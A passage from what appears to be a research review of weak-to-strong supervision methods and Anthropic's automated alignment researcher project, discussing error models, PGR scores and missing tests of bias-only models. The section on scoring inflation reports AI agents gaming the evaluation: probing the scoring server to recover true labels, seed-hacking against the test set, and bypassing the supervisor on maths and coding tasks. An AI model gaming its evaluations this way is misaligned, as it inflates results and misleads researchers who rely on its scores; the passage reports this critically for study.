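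These steps use no true labels, so the estimated error rates depend on the student's initial answers being informative. The error model is also partly circular, because its regressions predict the supervisor's label from whether the student and supervisor agree, which itself depends on that label. None of the listed features describes the answers themselves. A developer who suspected that the supervisor prefers longer answers could add the difference in length as a feature, so that the estimated error rates could vary with it.

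The 0.93 method relies even more on the student. It searches the student's hidden layers for a pattern that reverses when the two answers are swapped, as a judgment of quality should. The pattern alone doesn't determine which direction means "better", so the method picks the direction that agrees with most of the supervisor's labels. This assumes that the supervisor is right more often than wrong.

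### How much the scoring inflated the results

The agents had no direct access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. They could therefore use the test set as a validation set with true labels. Some agents tried many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. They also recovered the labels of the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours.

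On the other tasks, some agents bypassed the supervisor. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. The main search used chat preferences because that task was harder to exploit in this way.

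Removing these entries does not remove the advantage of choosing among many attempts by test score. MDL Curriculum is a simple variation on training with confident labels, yet it scored 0.68. The researchers' best score across four methods, including training with confident labels, was 0.23. Either small details matter a great deal or the feedback raised the agents' scores considerably, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

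Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' chat-preference methods to mathematics and coding, changing only numerical settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and Anthropic describes the coding score as double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It depended heavily on the student's initial answers, which were much less accurate for code.

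On Claude Sonnet 4, a harder test, EM Posterior's gain of half a point was within the noise. The researchers had only asked that model to choose A or B in a single token, without letting it reason first, so a better way of asking might have produced a larger gain. The results so far support the agents' best method on these two small models across three tasks, but they do not show that modelling the supervisor's errors helps a large production model.

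### No direct test of a bias-only model

None of these studies trained a student in a product with a bias-only model. The product confidence loss multiplies the supervisor's probabilities into the training target, and EM Posterior multiplies the odds from a prior by those from an error model. Neither method gives the suspected source of error to a separate model and then removes that model after training.

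The usual preference benchmarks could not easily provide such a test, because their "true" labels are people's choices. If those people favour longer answers, as in the earlier set of 1,000 comparisons with supervisor error, a student with the same bias can score higher than one that always picks the better answer. The chat test in the automated-researcher project partly avoids this problem because it includes RM-Bench, where the wrong answer sometimes has the more appealing style.

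The OpenAI team's artificial supervisors do not test this either, because their errors on long prompts were flipped labels. A direct test would need a supervisor biased towards longer answers on questions with known correct answers. Researchers could then compare ordinary training, product-of-experts training with a length expert, and a length-dependent noise channel, giving each method the same number of correct labels for tuning.
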